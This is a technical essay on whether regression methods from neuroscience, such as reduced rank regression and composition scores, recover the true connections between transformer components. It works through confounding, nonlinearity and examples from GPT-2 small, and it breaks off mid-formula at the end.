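Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025), in *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, regressed an attention layer's output at each position on its input at the same position and replaced the layer with the fitted map. Replacing eight attention layers of Mistral 7B lowered the average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 70.2 to 70.0. This small drop is weak evidence of how well the maps approximate the layers, because a method that removes eight attention layers scored 69.4. The gap was wider with 12 layers,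 where replacement scored 68.3 and removal scored 66.5.

In both studies the source is the target's own input, so the problem of two components sharing an input does not arise. Merullo et al. and Wang study connections between different components, but they identify those connections from the weights rather than by regression.

### Two components that read the same signal

The closest test with known wiring uses a small recurrent network. In *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating*, Barbosa, Proville and colleagues (2023) modeled two brain regions that communicate through one dimension in each direction. They simulated 1,000 noisy trials, subtracted the average response to each stimulus, and applied canonical correlation analysis to the ten largest principal components of each region.

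The analysis found two dimensions, as expected, and they aligned with the true connections. But the dimensions mixed signals travelling in opposite directions, and their number depended on how many principal components Barbosa and colleagues had kept. Feedback can't cause this mixing in a transformer that processes a fixed text, but shared input is a much bigger problem there because all the variation comes from the text.

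Suppose the stream contains a signal $z$ with variance 1, such as how formal the text is. Component A writes $a = z + e$, where $e$ is unrelated to $z$ and has variance 0.25. It represents everything else that A responds to. Component B reads $z$ directly from the stream and ignores A, so $b = z$. Regressing $b$ on $a$ gives

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)}{\mathrm{Var}(a)} = \frac{1}{1.25} = 0.8, \qquad R^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(a)\,\mathrm{Var}(b)} = \frac{1}{1.25} = 0.8 .$$

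A appears to account for 80 percent of B's variance, but changing what A writes would not affect B. The regression result would also hold on held-out text, because $z$ links the two components there too. Using more tokens would only make the estimated slope of 0.8 more precise.

Such a direction can also displace a real one. Suppose A writes a second, independent signal with variance 1, and a second unit in B responds to it with a gain of 0.5. The communicated variance of this real connection is $0.5^2 \times 1 = 0.25$, compared with $0.8^2 \times 1.25 = 0.8$ for the false one, so a rank-1 fit would keep the false connection and drop the real one.

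Shared input can also hide an effect. If B responds to both signals as $b = z - 0.8a$, the regression slope is $0.8 - 0.8 = 0$, even though raising A's write by one unit would lower B's by 0.8.

The earlier formula for the fitted weights covers any number of dimensions. Let $D$ be the matrix of A's true effects on B, and split everything else that affects B into $G^\top z + \eta$, where $G$ holds the effects of the shared inputs $z$, and $\eta$ is uncorrelated with both $a$ and $z$. The formula becomes

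$$W = D + \Sigma_a^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,z)\,G ,$$

where $\Sigma_a$ is the covariance of $a$. The second term is the omitted-variable bias. It is zero if the shared inputs do not covary with A's write or do not affect B. Its rank can be as high as the number of shared inputs, so five shared signals could produce a five-dimensional communication subspace between components that do not communicate.

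The shared inputs in a transformer include the writes of every other component. Suppose that the target is B's read, and that it is exactly linear: $y = R^\top\big(a + \sum_c \Delta_c\big)$, where the columns of $R$ are B's read vectors and the sum covers all other writes. Regressing $y$ on $a$ gives

$$W = R + \Sigma_a^{-1}\sum_c \mathrm{Cov}(a,\Delta_c)\,R .$$

Even in this simplest case, the regression recovers B's read matrix only if the other writes do not covary with A's writes along the directions B reads.

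### Controlling for other writes

If a researcher has recorded the shared inputs, partial regression can remove their linear influence. *An Efficient and Reliable Statistical Method for Estimating Functional Connectivity* describes the procedure for three nodes in a brain network. To relate nodes 1 and 2, one regresses each of them on node 3 and then correlates the two sets of residuals. For reduced rank regression, one regresses the source and the target on the controls $z$ and applies the method to the residuals. The result is the same as minimizing

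$$\|Y - XW - ZC\|_F^2$$

over all $W$ of rank at most $r$ and all $C$, where the rows of $Z$ contain the controls.

In the example with $b = z$, removing $z$ leaves $e$ in the source and nothing in the target, so the partial slope is correctly zero. If B responded to A, with $b = z + 0.5a$, the ordinary slope would be 1.3 and the partial slope would be 0.5, which is the true effect.

The control has to be the shared signal itself, because controlling for an approximate copy removes only part of the signal's effect on the slope. Suppose the researcher does not identify $z$ and instead controls for a third component that writes $z$ plus its own unrelated content of variance 0.25. With $b = z$, the slope for A falls only from 0.8 to 0.44.

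*Subspace communication in the hippocampal-retrosplenial axis* (2026) uses a related method, partial canonical correlation analysis, to find communication subspaces between two brain areas in mice while accounting for a third. The experimenters recorded from four areas of the hippocampal circuit and from the retrosplenial cortex, with up to 1,024 channels. Wu and Pillow describe reduced rank regression as inherently pairwise. Partial canonical correlation analysis addresses that limitation, but it can't account for unrecorded areas.

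Some neuroscience methods do not try to separate communication from shared input. *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (Kong, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, treats signals shared between regions as communication and private signals as local computation. A signal that two regions both receive from a third would then count as communication between them. The survey lists identifying causal links and the direction of communication as open challenges.

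Researchers can record every write in a transformer, but controlling for all of them would be a mistake. If A affects B through an intermediate component M, this indirect influence is part of A's driving effect, and controlling for M's write removes it.

Controlling for M can even make A appear to affect B when it does not. Suppose M writes $m = a + h$, where $h$ is an independent signal in the stream, and B responds only to $h$, so $b = h$. A has no effect on B, and the ordinary regression of $b$ on $a$ correctly gives a slope of zero. But $b = m - a$, so a regression that includes $m$ gives A a slope of $-1$ and fits perfectly.

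To estimate driving directions, the controls should therefore exclude everything downstream of A. They can include the residual stream below A and the outputs of components that run in parallel with it, such as the other heads in its layer. Every control also reduces precision. If the controls predict 99 percent of A's variance along some direction, a regression with the same error variance needs about 100 times as many tokens to estimate the effect along that direction as precisely as it would without them.

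### What varies once the stream is fixed

Holding the residual stream $x$ below A fixed controls for everything that A and B both inherit from earlier layers. But if A is an MLP layer, its write is an exact function of that stream, $a = f(x)$, so fixing $x$ also fixes $a$.

Causal inference requires what statisticians call positivity. To estimate what happens when the source takes a certain value, that value must be possible at each value of the shared inputs. An MLP layer violates this completely. Suppose

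$$b = \alpha f(x) + \beta a, \qquad a = f(x) .$$

Recordings determine only the sum $\alpha + \beta$. If the sum is 2, B might respond to A's write with a gain of 2, or it might compute $2f(x)$ from the stream without using A's write. Both versions give identical activations on every text, but adding 1 to A's write would raise B's output by 2 in the first version and leave it unchanged in the second.

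*Causal Estimation with Functional Confounders* (2021) uses similar algebra for the reverse case, in which the shared input is a function of the source. This can happen in a transformer if what A writes identifies the text. *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2019) shows that if the recorded causes eventually reveal the shared input, positivity fails as their number grows. Recording more of A's dimensions may therefore improve predictions of B while making it harder to separate A's influence from the stream's.

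Linear partial regression does not fully avoid the problem. It removes only the part of A's write that is linear in the stream. The remainder is still a function of the stream, and B can depend on the same function without reading A. Whipp's results suggest that the size of this remainder would vary widely between layers, since a linear map from the layer's input left 78 percent of the variance unexplained in one GPT-2 layer and 0.4 percent in another.

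For example, let $x$ be a scalar with a standard normal distribution. A writes $a = x^2$, and B computes $b = x + x^2$ from the stream without using A's output. Since $x$ and $x^2$ are uncorrelated, controlling linearly for $x$ removes the $x$ term from $b$ but leaves the $x^2$ term. Both residuals are then $x^2 - 1$, so the partial regression has a slope of 1 and an $R^2$ of 1, although A has no effect on B.

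Linear control works if the target depends linearly on the stream. Suppose B comes immediately after A and its read is $y = R^\top(x + a)$, ignoring normalization. Regressing $y$ on both $x$ and $a$ then recovers $R$, as long as no direction of $a$ is an exact linear function of $x$. But researchers can read $R$ directly from the model's weights.

Attention heads are different because their writes also depend on the stream at other positions. The stream entering GPT-2's first layer at each position depends only on the token and its position, so it is identical in two texts that both have "bank" as the tenth token. A head's write there can still differ, because the head may attend to "river" in one text and "money" in the other. Controlling for the stream at the current position therefore leaves some variation in A's write.

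That variation can still reflect shared inputs, though. Other heads in the layer can also attend to "river", and B may receive the information from one of them. The researcher can add the other 11 heads in the layer as controls, which have 704 coordinates in total before their output matrices. But a later head can also attend to the position of "river" and pass the information to B without involving A. To block that route, the researcher has to control for the stream at the earlier positions, and fixing all of those streams fully determines A's write again.

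## What a linear fit finds when the mapping is nonlinear

Predictive and driving directions can differ even without shared inputs. Suppose only the source affects the target, and the source varies in every direction. If the target is a linear function of the source, least squares recovers the right weights whatever the source's distribution. Wu and Pillow note that reduced rank regression still finds the linear map with the smallest squared error when the function is nonlinear. But depending on the function and the source's distribution, that map can give weight to directions that don't drive the target.

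### Regression weights as average slopes

When the source has a normal distribution, the weights have a simple meaning. Let $f(x)$ be the activity of one target unit, and let the gradient $\nabla f(x)$ list its slopes with respect to each source unit. Stein's lemma, from 1972, states that

$$\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, f(x)) = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x)] .$$

The left side is what least squares returns with unlimited data. The right side is the gradient averaged over the source's distribution.

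The proof is short in one dimension. The density $\varphi$ of a standard normal variable has the derivative $-x\varphi(x)$, so integration by parts gives

$$\mathbb{E}[x f(x)] = -\int f(x)\,\varphi'(x)\,dx = \int f'(x)\,\varphi(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}[f'(x)] .$$

The function may have kinks but no jumps, and it must not grow so fast that these averages become infinite.

With several target units, each column of $W$ is the average gradient of one target unit, so $W^\top v$ is the average rate at which the target changes as the source shifts along $v$. Shifting the source slightly along $v$ at many tokens, dividing each resulting change by the size of the shift, and averaging would give the same answer. *Review of ensemble gradients for robust optimisation* (2023) stresses that the regression estimates this average, not the gradient at any particular point.

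For example, suppose the target is $\mathrm{ReLU}(u^\top x)$, where $u$ has length one and $x$ is normal with mean zero. ReLU is similar to GPT-2's nonlinearity but simpler. It keeps positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero. Its slope is 1 for half of the data and 0 for the other half, so the fitted weights are $u/2$. The fit recovers the direction of $u$, and the linear prediction accounts for 73 percent of the target's variance.

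The fit is much weaker if the unit is rarely active. If $u^\top x$ has variance 1 and the target is $\mathrm{ReLU}(u^\top x - 2)$, the unit is active on 2.3 percent of tokens. The fit still finds the right direction, but its slope is only 0.023, compared with a true slope of 1 whenever the unit is active, and its $R^2$ is 0.09.

Suppose the target is $(u^\top x)^2$. Its gradient is $2(u^\top x)\,u$, which points along $u$ for half of the data and along $-u$ for the other half. The average gradient is zero, so the regression does not recover $u$, even though $u^\top x$ determines the target.

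### Sources that are not Gaussian

ReLU and the square are both examples of a single-index model, in which the target depends on the source only through one combination:

$$y = g(\beta^\top x) + \text{noise}.$$

Linear regression can recover the direction of $\beta$ even when $g$ is unknown. Duan and Li (1991), in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, credit this result to David Brillinger's work from 1977 and 1982. Li and Duan (1989) proved the result for least squares and a broad class of other regression methods in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*.

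The source does not have to be normal for this. Li and Duan's main condition is that the average of $x$, given the value of $\beta^\top x$, is a linear function of that value. If the source has mean zero, this means

$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid \beta^\top x] = \frac{\Sigma\beta}{\mathrm{Var}(\beta^\top x)}\,\beta^\top x .$$

The least-squares weights are then

$$W = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[x\,g(\beta^\top x)] = k\beta, \qquad k = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(\beta^\top x,\ g(\beta^\top x)\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(\beta^\top x)} .$$

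The factor $k$ is positive for any function that rises with its input, and zero for the square of an input distributed symmetrically around zero. *Merging Two Cultures* (2021) suggests plotting $y$ against the fitted combination after the regression to see the shape of $g$. If $k$ is zero, the regression gives no direction to plot against.

The condition holds for elliptical distributions, whose density is constant on concentric ellipsoids of the same shape. These include the normal distribution and many with heavier tails. If the condition fails, the fitted direction can be wrong even with unlimited data. Duan and Li derive a bound on this error.

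Transformer activations need not be elliptical. Cook and Li (2002) note in *Dimension Reduction for Conditional Mean in Regression* that almost all low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data are nearly normal, which gives some reason for optimism. But this applies to randomly chosen directions, and training does not randomly choose the directions a component reads. A component may well read a feature that is zero at most tokens and large at a few.

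*On Stein's Identity and Near-Optimal Estimation in High-dimensional Index Models* (2017) handles non-Gaussian sources with versions of Stein's lemma that replace $\Sigma^{-1}x$ with the negative gradient of the log density of $x$. That gradient would be hard to estimate for a stream with 768 dimensions.

### All, part or none of the relevant subspace

A target may depend on several combinations of source units at once. Cook and Li define the central mean subspace for this situation. It is the smallest subspace for which the average target activity depends only on the source's position within that subspace. If the columns of $\gamma$ span it, then

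$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid x] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \gamma^\top x] .$$

This is the nonlinear counterpart of a communication subspace, since it allows any function of $\gamma^\top x$, not only a linear one. Cook and Li define it for a single target variable. For a target with many units, one can take the smallest subspace that works for all of them.

Cook and Li prove that the least-squares weights lie in the central mean subspace if the average of $x$ given $\gamma^\top x$ is linear in $\gamma^\top x$. So with unlimited data and an elliptically distributed source, every direction that reduced rank regression finds lies in this subspace, but it can miss other directions in the subspace.

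A linear fit recovers the whole communication subspace if the average gradients of the target units span it and the chosen rank is high enough. A layer of ReLU neurons with normally distributed inputs meets the first condition, because each neuron's average gradient is a positive multiple of its read vector. With a single target unit, the fit yields only one direction, so it cannot recover a subspace of two or more dimensions.

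For a partial recovery, take two independent standard normal source units and the target

$$y = x_1(1 + x_2) .$$

In the target $x_1 + x_1 x_2$, $x_2$ controls how strongly $x_1$ affects the output. The gradient is $(1 + x_2,\ x_1)$, which averages to $(1, 0)$. The linear regression finds $x_1$ but misses $x_2$, and it explains half of the variance. For the target $(u^\top x)^2$, it recovers none of the subspace.

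Other methods can find some of the missing directions. Principal Hessian directions, for example, uses the matrix $H = \mathbb{E}[(y - \mathbb{E}y)\,xx^\top]$ for uncorrelated source units with variance 1. It detects curvature, so it finds $u$ when the target is $(u^\top x)^2$. The method needs an additional condition on how the source's variance relates to the target, which normally distributed sources satisfy.

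Cook and Li's own method avoids that condition. It starts with the least-squares slope and repeatedly multiplies it by $H$. For $y = x_1(1 + x_2)$, the slope is $(1, 0)$, and one multiplication gives $(0, 1)$, the direction the regression missed. For the square, the starting slope is zero, so the method finds no direction.

A third approach averages the matrix $\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top$ instead of the gradient itself, so slopes with opposite signs don't cancel. *Efficient Estimation of the Central Mean Subspace via Smoothed Gradient Outer Products* (2023) develops a version for data where the function is unknown. In a transformer, researchers can compute the gradients directly.

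### A perfect fit in the wrong direction

In the examples so far, the regression missed directions. When the source distribution is far from elliptical, it can also return a direction that has no effect on the target. Suppose the source has two units, a standard normal variable $x_1$ and $x_2 = x_1^2 - 1$. The target computes $x_1^2$ from $x_1$ and does not use $x_2$.

The two source units are uncorrelated, with variances 1 and 2, so the source varies in every direction. Since $x_1^2 = x_2 + 1$, the regression fits perfectly with a weight of 1 on $x_2$ and 0 on $x_1$. Yet changing $x_2$ alone would leave the target unchanged, while shifting $x_1$ by $\delta$ would change it by $2x_1\delta + \delta^2$.

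| Source | Target | Fitted weights | $R^2$ | Direction that drives the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean zero | $\mathrm{ReLU}(u^\top x)$ | $u/2$ | 0.73 | $u$ |
| Normal, mean zero | $(u^\top x)^2$ | 0 | 0 | $u$ |
| $x_1$ normal, $x_2 = x_1^2 - 1$ | $x_1^2$ | 0 for $x_1$, 1 for $x_2$ | 1 | $x_1$ |

Of the three fits, only the one with the highest $R^2$ identifies a wrong direction. Held-out text would not reveal the mistake, because the relationship between $x_1$ and $x_2$ holds there too. A nonlinear regression would not solve the problem either. If it included $x_1^2$ as a predictor, no recording could separate the effects of $x_1^2$ and $x_2$, because they differ only by a constant.

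Even the central mean subspace does not exist here. The target is a function of $x_1$ alone and also a function of $x_2$ alone, so there are two one-dimensional candidates with no direction in common. Cook and Li prove that the subspace exists if the possible source values form an open set that is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Their result does not apply here because the source values lie on a parabola.

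The residual stream often contains this kind of redundancy, because MLP layers add nonlinear functions of features that remain in the stream. As with the shared inputs discussed earlier, a regression can then attribute an effect of the original feature to the layer's output.

A linear fit can also find the wrong direction within the output of one layer. Suppose two source neurons compute $n_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ and $n_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ from a stream signal $z$, and the target computes $|n_1 - n_2|$. Only one of the two neurons is active at a time, so $|n_1 - n_2| = n_1 + n_2$ on every text, and the regression fits perfectly with weights $(1, 1)$. But shifting both neurons by the same amount has no effect on the target, because it leaves $n_1 - n_2$ unchanged. The direction that drives the target, $(1, -1)$, is perpendicular to the fitted one, so the fit makes that direction look private.

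### Gates, normalization and attention

How much these problems matter depends on the part of the transformer. An ordinary MLP layer writes the sum of $g(r_m^\top x)\,w_m$ over its neurons. If the stream were normal, regressing that write on the stream would give

$$W^\top = \sum_m k_m\, w_m r_m^\top, \qquad k_m = \mathbb{E}[g'(r_m^\top x)] .$$

The linear fit weights each neuron's read and write vectors by the neuron's average slope, so rarely active neurons contribute little. Reduced rank regression then ranks directions of the combined map by communicated variance, which reduces these neurons' influence further. A direction that matters greatly at a few tokens can easily rank too low to be kept.

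Many newer models have gated MLP layers, in which a neuron computes $g(p^\top x)\,(q^\top x)$, and the first factor gates the signal in the second. Suppose $g$ is ReLU, and the gate input $p^\top x$ and the signal $q^\top x$ are independent standard normal variables. The fitted weights are $0.40\,q$, because the gate's average value is 0.40, and $R^2$ is 0.32. The regression gives $p$ no weight, although a shift along $p$ can turn the neuron on or off. If the signal's average were not zero, $p$ would appear in the fit with a weight proportional to that average.

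Layer normalization is a milder problem. It multiplies the stream vector by a positive factor, which is smaller where the vector is longer. Suppose a component reads a signal with mean zero, and the factor is 1 at half the positions and 0.1 at the rest, independently of the signal. The fitted slope is then 0.55 and $R^2$ is 0.60. The factor cannot reverse the signal's sign, so the average slope stays positive. However, the regression can miss a direction that affects the component only by lengthening the stream vector.

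A stream vector $x_j$ affects an attention head's write along two paths: the value path, through the output-value matrix $M = W_O W_V$, and the attention weights. Ignoring layer normalization, the combined effect for an earlier position $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial \Delta_h(i)}{\partial x_j} = A_{ij}\Big[M + \big(Mx_j - \Delta_h(i)\big)\,\kappa_i^\top\Big],$$

where $\kappa_i$ is the gradient of the attention score with respect to $x_j$. In GPT-2 small it equals $W_K^\top W_Q x_i / 8$. The term $M$ describes what the head moves from position $j$. The other term describes how the write changes when the head attends more to position $j$ and less to the others.

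A pooled regression handles the value path fairly well. Suppose the source is the stream vector $x$ at one attended position, with mean zero, and everything the head takes from other positions is unrelated to it. If the attention weight is $A$, the fitted weights are

$$W = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[A\,xx^\top]\,M^\top .$$

Softmax weights are positive, so the matrix $\mathbb{E}[A\,xx^\top]$ is invertible whenever $\Sigma$ is. $W$ therefore has the same rank as $M$. If $A$ does not depend on $x$, $W$ is $M^\top$ multiplied by the average attention weight, and the source directions are correct. If the head attends more to some values of $x$ than to others, the rank is still correct but the directions can be distorted.

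A linear fit is more likely to miss the effect through the attention weights. When the head attends more to position $j$, the change in what it writes depends on what it would otherwise have moved. This change may be positive in one text and negative in another, so its average can be close to zero.

Weighting A's writes by B's attention, as suggested earlier for choosing the source, removes the problem for the value path by treating the attention weights as given. If A affects B mainly by changing where B attends, this source leaves out most of the effect.

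### When the sign depends on context

Opposite effects cancel in many dimensions just as they do for a single unit. Suppose the true map is $W_c$ in context $c$, which occurs with probability $p_c$, and the source has the same mean and covariance in every context. The pooled regression then gives

$$W = \sum_c p_c W_c .$$

If the map is $D$ in half of the data and $-D$ in the other half, $W$ is zero, however many dimensions $D$ has. The value path of a single attention head can't flip the map's sign like this because attention weights are positive, but a gated MLP neuron can, because its response to the gate input changes sign with the signal.

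In this example, the average target activity is zero for every value of the source, so the central mean subspace has dimension zero. The source still determines how far the target is from zero. *On dimension reduction in conditional dependence models* (2025) makes the general point that a source can affect other aspects of the target's distribution, such as its covariance, separately from its mean. Methods designed only for the mean cannot find such effects unless they also account for the context.

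The pooled slope may also be nonzero but misleading if the source's mean differs between contexts. Suppose $y = x$ in one context and $y = -x$ in another, the two are equally common, and $x$ has variance 1 in each. If $x$ averages 2 in the first context and 0 in the second, the pooled slope is 0.5, although the slopes within the contexts are 1 and -1. The slopes within the contexts cancel as before, but the first context has higher averages of both $x$ and $y$, which creates a positive relationship in the pooled data.

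### Small fluctuations around a fixed stimulus

V2 probably responds nonlinearly to V1. Semedo defends the linear method on the grounds that it analyzes small fluctuations around the average response to a fixed stimulus, and any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough range.

If $u^\top x$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, a linear fit of $(u^\top x)^2$ has a slope of 2 and an $R^2$ of 0.995, because nearly all the data lie on the same rising part of the curve. With a mean of zero, the same function gave a slope of zero.

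Semedo's comparison across stripe orientations, described earlier, tested this defence. Performance fell smoothly as the difference in orientation grew, reaching about 75 percent when the orientations were at right angles.

Semedo also ran the analysis on simulated V2 responses, generated from the recorded V1 activity with one fixed linear map and random spiking. Performance stayed high for every combination of orientations, so the decline in the real data did not come from changes in V1's activity patterns between orientations. Semedo interprets the decline as evidence that the V1–V2 mapping is not strictly linear and that each subspace is a local approximation of that mapping.

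In another set of simulations, Semedo generated target activity from maps of known rank. Some used a linear map followed by random spiking, and others squared the linear combinations before generating the spikes. Reduced rank regression closely recovered the number of dimensions in both cases. The squaring probably did little harm because the combinations used spike counts whose means had not been subtracted, so they would usually vary around a nonzero value, where the square has a slope. Semedo notes that the method requires some linear component in the relationship, so that the source and target are correlated.

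Semedo also looked for nonlinear interactions that the linear fit might have missed. He subtracted the linear predictions from the V2 activity and applied distance covariance analysis, which can detect any kind of statistical dependence. A relationship between V1 and the remaining V2 activity still appeared, but the V1 directions involved lay within the communication subspace that the linear method had identified. For these recordings, at least, the linear method seems to have found the right subspace despite missing part of the relationship.

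This defence does not apply to pooled text, because a corpus has no fixed stimulus around which activations vary slightly. Different texts can move a neuron from the flat part of its nonlinearity to the steep part, or switch a head's attention from one token to another. A linear fit then averages over very different local slopes. Even if activations within each context were close to normally distributed, a mixture of many contexts could be far from elliptical, so the results for elliptical sources might not apply either.

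Restricting the data to one kind of text would bring the analysis closer to Semedo's, but the differences between texts may still be large.

### When the receiver has its own dynamics

Gozel and Doiron (2024), in *Between-area communication through the lens of within-area neuronal dynamics*, tested reduced rank regression on a simulated network with known wiring. The network had a sender area and a receiver area, each with 40,000 excitatory and 10,000 inhibitory neurons on a square grid. The sender projected to the receiver but received no connections back. For each analysis, Gozel and Doiron sampled 50 neurons from each area and counted their spikes in 50-millisecond bins.

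They then disturbed the balance between excitation and inhibition in one network at a time, either by making inhibitory connections reach further or by making inhibition slower. Both changes can produce waves or patches of activity across the network. Disturbing the sender improved prediction of the receiver, but disturbing the receiver made prediction worse and lowered the selected rank, although the connections from sender to receiver had not changed.

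Gozel and Doiron traced the loss of prediction to two mechanisms. To test for nonlinearity, they stimulated a disturbed network with inputs of 7 spikes per second to one half of the grid and 3 to the other, and then the reverse. In a linear network, the two responses would add up to the response to a uniform input of 10 spikes per second. With wide-reaching inhibition, the sum differed from the uniform response by an average of 5.3 spikes per second per neuron, compared with 1.1 with slow inhibition. Wide-reaching inhibition had therefore made the mapping strongly nonlinear.

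To test whether the receiver generated its own activity, Gozel and Doiron replayed the same sender activity twice and changed only the starting voltages of the receiver's excitatory neurons. With slow inhibition, the large-scale activity patterns differed between the two runs, and the differences acted like noise in the regression. With wide-reaching inhibition, the large-scale patterns were nearly the same, so the sender was reliably driving the receiver even though the linear measure captured less of its influence.

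Chaotic receiver activity of this kind has no direct equivalent when a transformer processes a fixed text, but the nonlinear mechanism still applies. Low $R^2$ or low rank between two components can therefore reflect how the target transforms its input, even if the source strongly affects the target.

### Letting a third variable change the map

A newer method keeps reduced rank regression but allows the map to vary. Celotto, Sooter and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the modulation of interactions between neuronal populations*, add a modulator $z$, such as an animal's running speed or the activity of a third brain area. In the notation used here, the map from source to target becomes

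$$W(z) = W_0 + \sum_i (c_i^\top z)\, a_i b_i^\top .$$

$W_0$ is the average map, since $z$ has mean zero. Each term in the sum is a multiplicative interaction channel that connects a source pattern $a_i$ to a target pattern $b_i$, with a strength that depends on the modulator pattern $c_i$.

Celotto and colleagues first use regression to remove the direct linear effects of $z$ from both the source and the target, so that a modulator driving both isn't mistaken for communication between them. They then fit $W_0$ with reduced rank regression and fit the channels to what remains. They use held-out data to choose the number of channels.

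In one simulation, a source unit $x_1$ affected the target directly, while the effect of another unit, $x_2$, was proportional to a modulator $z$. Ordinary reduced rank regression using $x_2$ alone explained none of the target's variance, however strong the modulated effect was. The new method found one multiplicative channel whenever the modulated effect was present. It also explained more variance than separate regressions fitted to data grouped by the value of $z$.

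Limiting the number of channels makes the method practical for high-dimensional data. With 768 dimensions each for source, target and modulator, an unrestricted interaction has about 453 million weights, while a single channel has 2,304.

Celotto and colleagues applied the method to mouse recordings, with axons from the prefrontal cortex as the source and a group of inhibitory neurons in V1 as the target. The modulator combined pupil size and running speed. They found significant modulation in 13 of 28 sessions, where it accounted for 0.7 percent of the target's variance on average. Restricting the modulated source patterns to the average communication subspace significantly reduced the variance explained, but the same restriction on the target patterns did not. Some prefrontal patterns therefore helped predict V1 activity only in particular behavioral states, and the average map did not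 include them.

A transformer's architecture provides many of the modulators. An attention head multiplies a linear function of the source by the attention weight, so its value path has exactly the form of this model, with that weight as the modulator. The same form applies when the modulator is the normalization factor or, for a gated neuron's signal, the gate's output. Researchers can record all of these and multiply the source by the relevant one before running an ordinary regression. The multiplicative model is more useful when they do not know which part of the stream modulates the connection. However, Celotto and colleagues describe its channels as correlational, so it cannot distinguish a modulator that the target uses from one that only varies with the target.

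## Channels read directly from the weights

Regression estimates an unknown map from source to target, but the map for the direct path between two transformer components is already in the model's weights. Component A adds its write $a$ to the residual stream, and component B multiplies the stream by an input matrix $R$, written here with one read vector per row. Apart from normalization, A's direct contribution to B's read is $Ra$, so estimating $R$ from thousands of tokens seems pointless.

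B applies the same $R$ to the sum of all writes, so its readable directions are the same for every writer. Writers differ only in how much of their output lies along those directions, and that amount is rarely zero. In GPT-2 small, a head writes into 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, and a later head reads 64 dimensions for its keys. If the two subspaces have random orientations, one twelfth of a write's squared length lies in the readable subspace on average, and almost certainly no direction of the write is completely unreadable. Counting shared dimensions therefore can't separate connected heads from unconnected ones, so researchers need a graded measure.

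### The composition score and communicated variance

Elhage and colleagues introduced such a measure, the composition score:

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F} .$$

Here $W$ is the writer's output matrix, not a matrix of regression weights, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For a writing head, $W = W_O W_V$. The reader's matrix depends on which part of a later head receives the write. Value composition uses the later head's $W_O W_V$, key composition uses its $W_Q^\top W_K$, and query composition uses the transpose of that product. Key composition doesn't use $W_K$ alone because, as Wang explains, a key direction that no query direction matches can't affect attention, and the product gives it no weight.

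The score has a simple relation to reduced rank regression. Suppose the writer's input $u$ has mean zero and covariance $\Sigma_u$, so that $a = Wu$ has covariance $\Sigma_a = W\Sigma_u W^\top$. Let the target be the direct contribution alone, $y = Ra$. Reduced rank regression then looks for the matrix $R_r$ of rank $r$ that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\|Ra - R_r a\|^2 = \|(R - R_r)\,\Sigma_a^{1/2}\|_F^2 .$$

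The solution keeps the $r$ largest singular components of $R\Sigma_a^{1/2}$. Their squared singular values are the communicated variances $c_j$, with the total

$$\sum_j c_j = \|R\,\Sigma_a^{1/2}\|_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big(RW\,\Sigma_u\,W^\top R^\top\big).$$

If the writer's inputs are white (uncorrelated with variance 1), this total is $\|RW\|_F^2$. The squared composition score is then the communicated variance divided by the product of the variance of A's write, $\|W\|_F^2$, and the reader's total squared gain, $\|R\|_F^2$.

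Real inputs are far from white, as Salfati's measurements of GPT-2's stream show. Suppose one component writes the language of a text along one stream direction and the tense of the verb along another, both with gain 1, and a later component reads language with gain 3 and tense with gain 1. The composition score is 0.71 for any text. In a corpus of mixed languages where both signals have variance 1, the communicated variance is 9 for language and 1 for tense, but in an English-only corpus the variance for language falls to 0.

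The weights determine the channel available to the model, and the covariance determines which part of it the model uses on a given body of text. The activation-aware compression method of Qi and colleagues solves the same problem, with one known weight matrix as $R$.

The singular values of $RW$ show how many dimensions a channel is spread over, but $C$ loses this information by combining them into one number. The score can also be low even when B receives everything that A writes. If $R$ and $W$ are both the identity matrix, for example, $C^2 = 1/d$ for a stream of $d$ dimensions, which is exactly the average for randomly oriented matrices. Wang considers this the right result for a measure of selective alignment, but it also means that an MLP layer whose read vectors cover the stream evenly would score at chance with every writer.

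### Single components stand out in GPT-2 small

Merullo and colleagues tested the composition score on a set of attention heads whose interactions other researchers had already worked out. The heads help GPT-2 small complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to lunch, and Tom paid for" with the name that appears only once. A mover head copies a name from the context to the output, and inhibition heads reduce its attention to the repeated name. The inhibition score measures how well the inhibition heads do this by subtracting the mover head's attention to the first mention of the repeated name from its attention to the correct name.

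Whole-matrix composition scores were too noisy to be useful, since pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. Merullo and colleagues then used the singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 rank-one components, and scored each component separately. One component of inhibition head 8.6 (head 6 in layer 8, counting from zero) scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's components when paired with mover head 9.9. Each of the other inhibition heads also had one dominant component. Two components connected a head that detects repeated tokens to the inhibition heads.

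Deleting the highest-scoring component from one inhibition head at a time usually reduced the inhibition score by 7 to 14 percent, but made little difference for one of the four heads. Merullo and colleagues also tried keeping only the highest-scoring component of each inhibition head, which lowered the average inhibition score from 0.7 to about 0.3. Keeping only the component with the largest singular value lowered it to 0.04. The mover head therefore relied on a different direction from the one each inhibition head writes most strongly, and finding that direction required the weights of both heads.

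Merullo and colleagues also found that a component of head 8.3 scored very high with the mover head, but this task hardly uses that connection. Deleting the component changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 tends to attend to words that could plausibly come next. For example, it attends from "eating" back to "pork", but not from "drinking" to "pork". Adding the component's output direction to the stream on web text had only a small and inconsistent effect on the mover head's attention.

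The reason that splitting the matrix helps is that the squared whole-matrix score is a weighted average:

$$C^2(R, W) = \sum_l q_l\, C^2(R, W_l),$$

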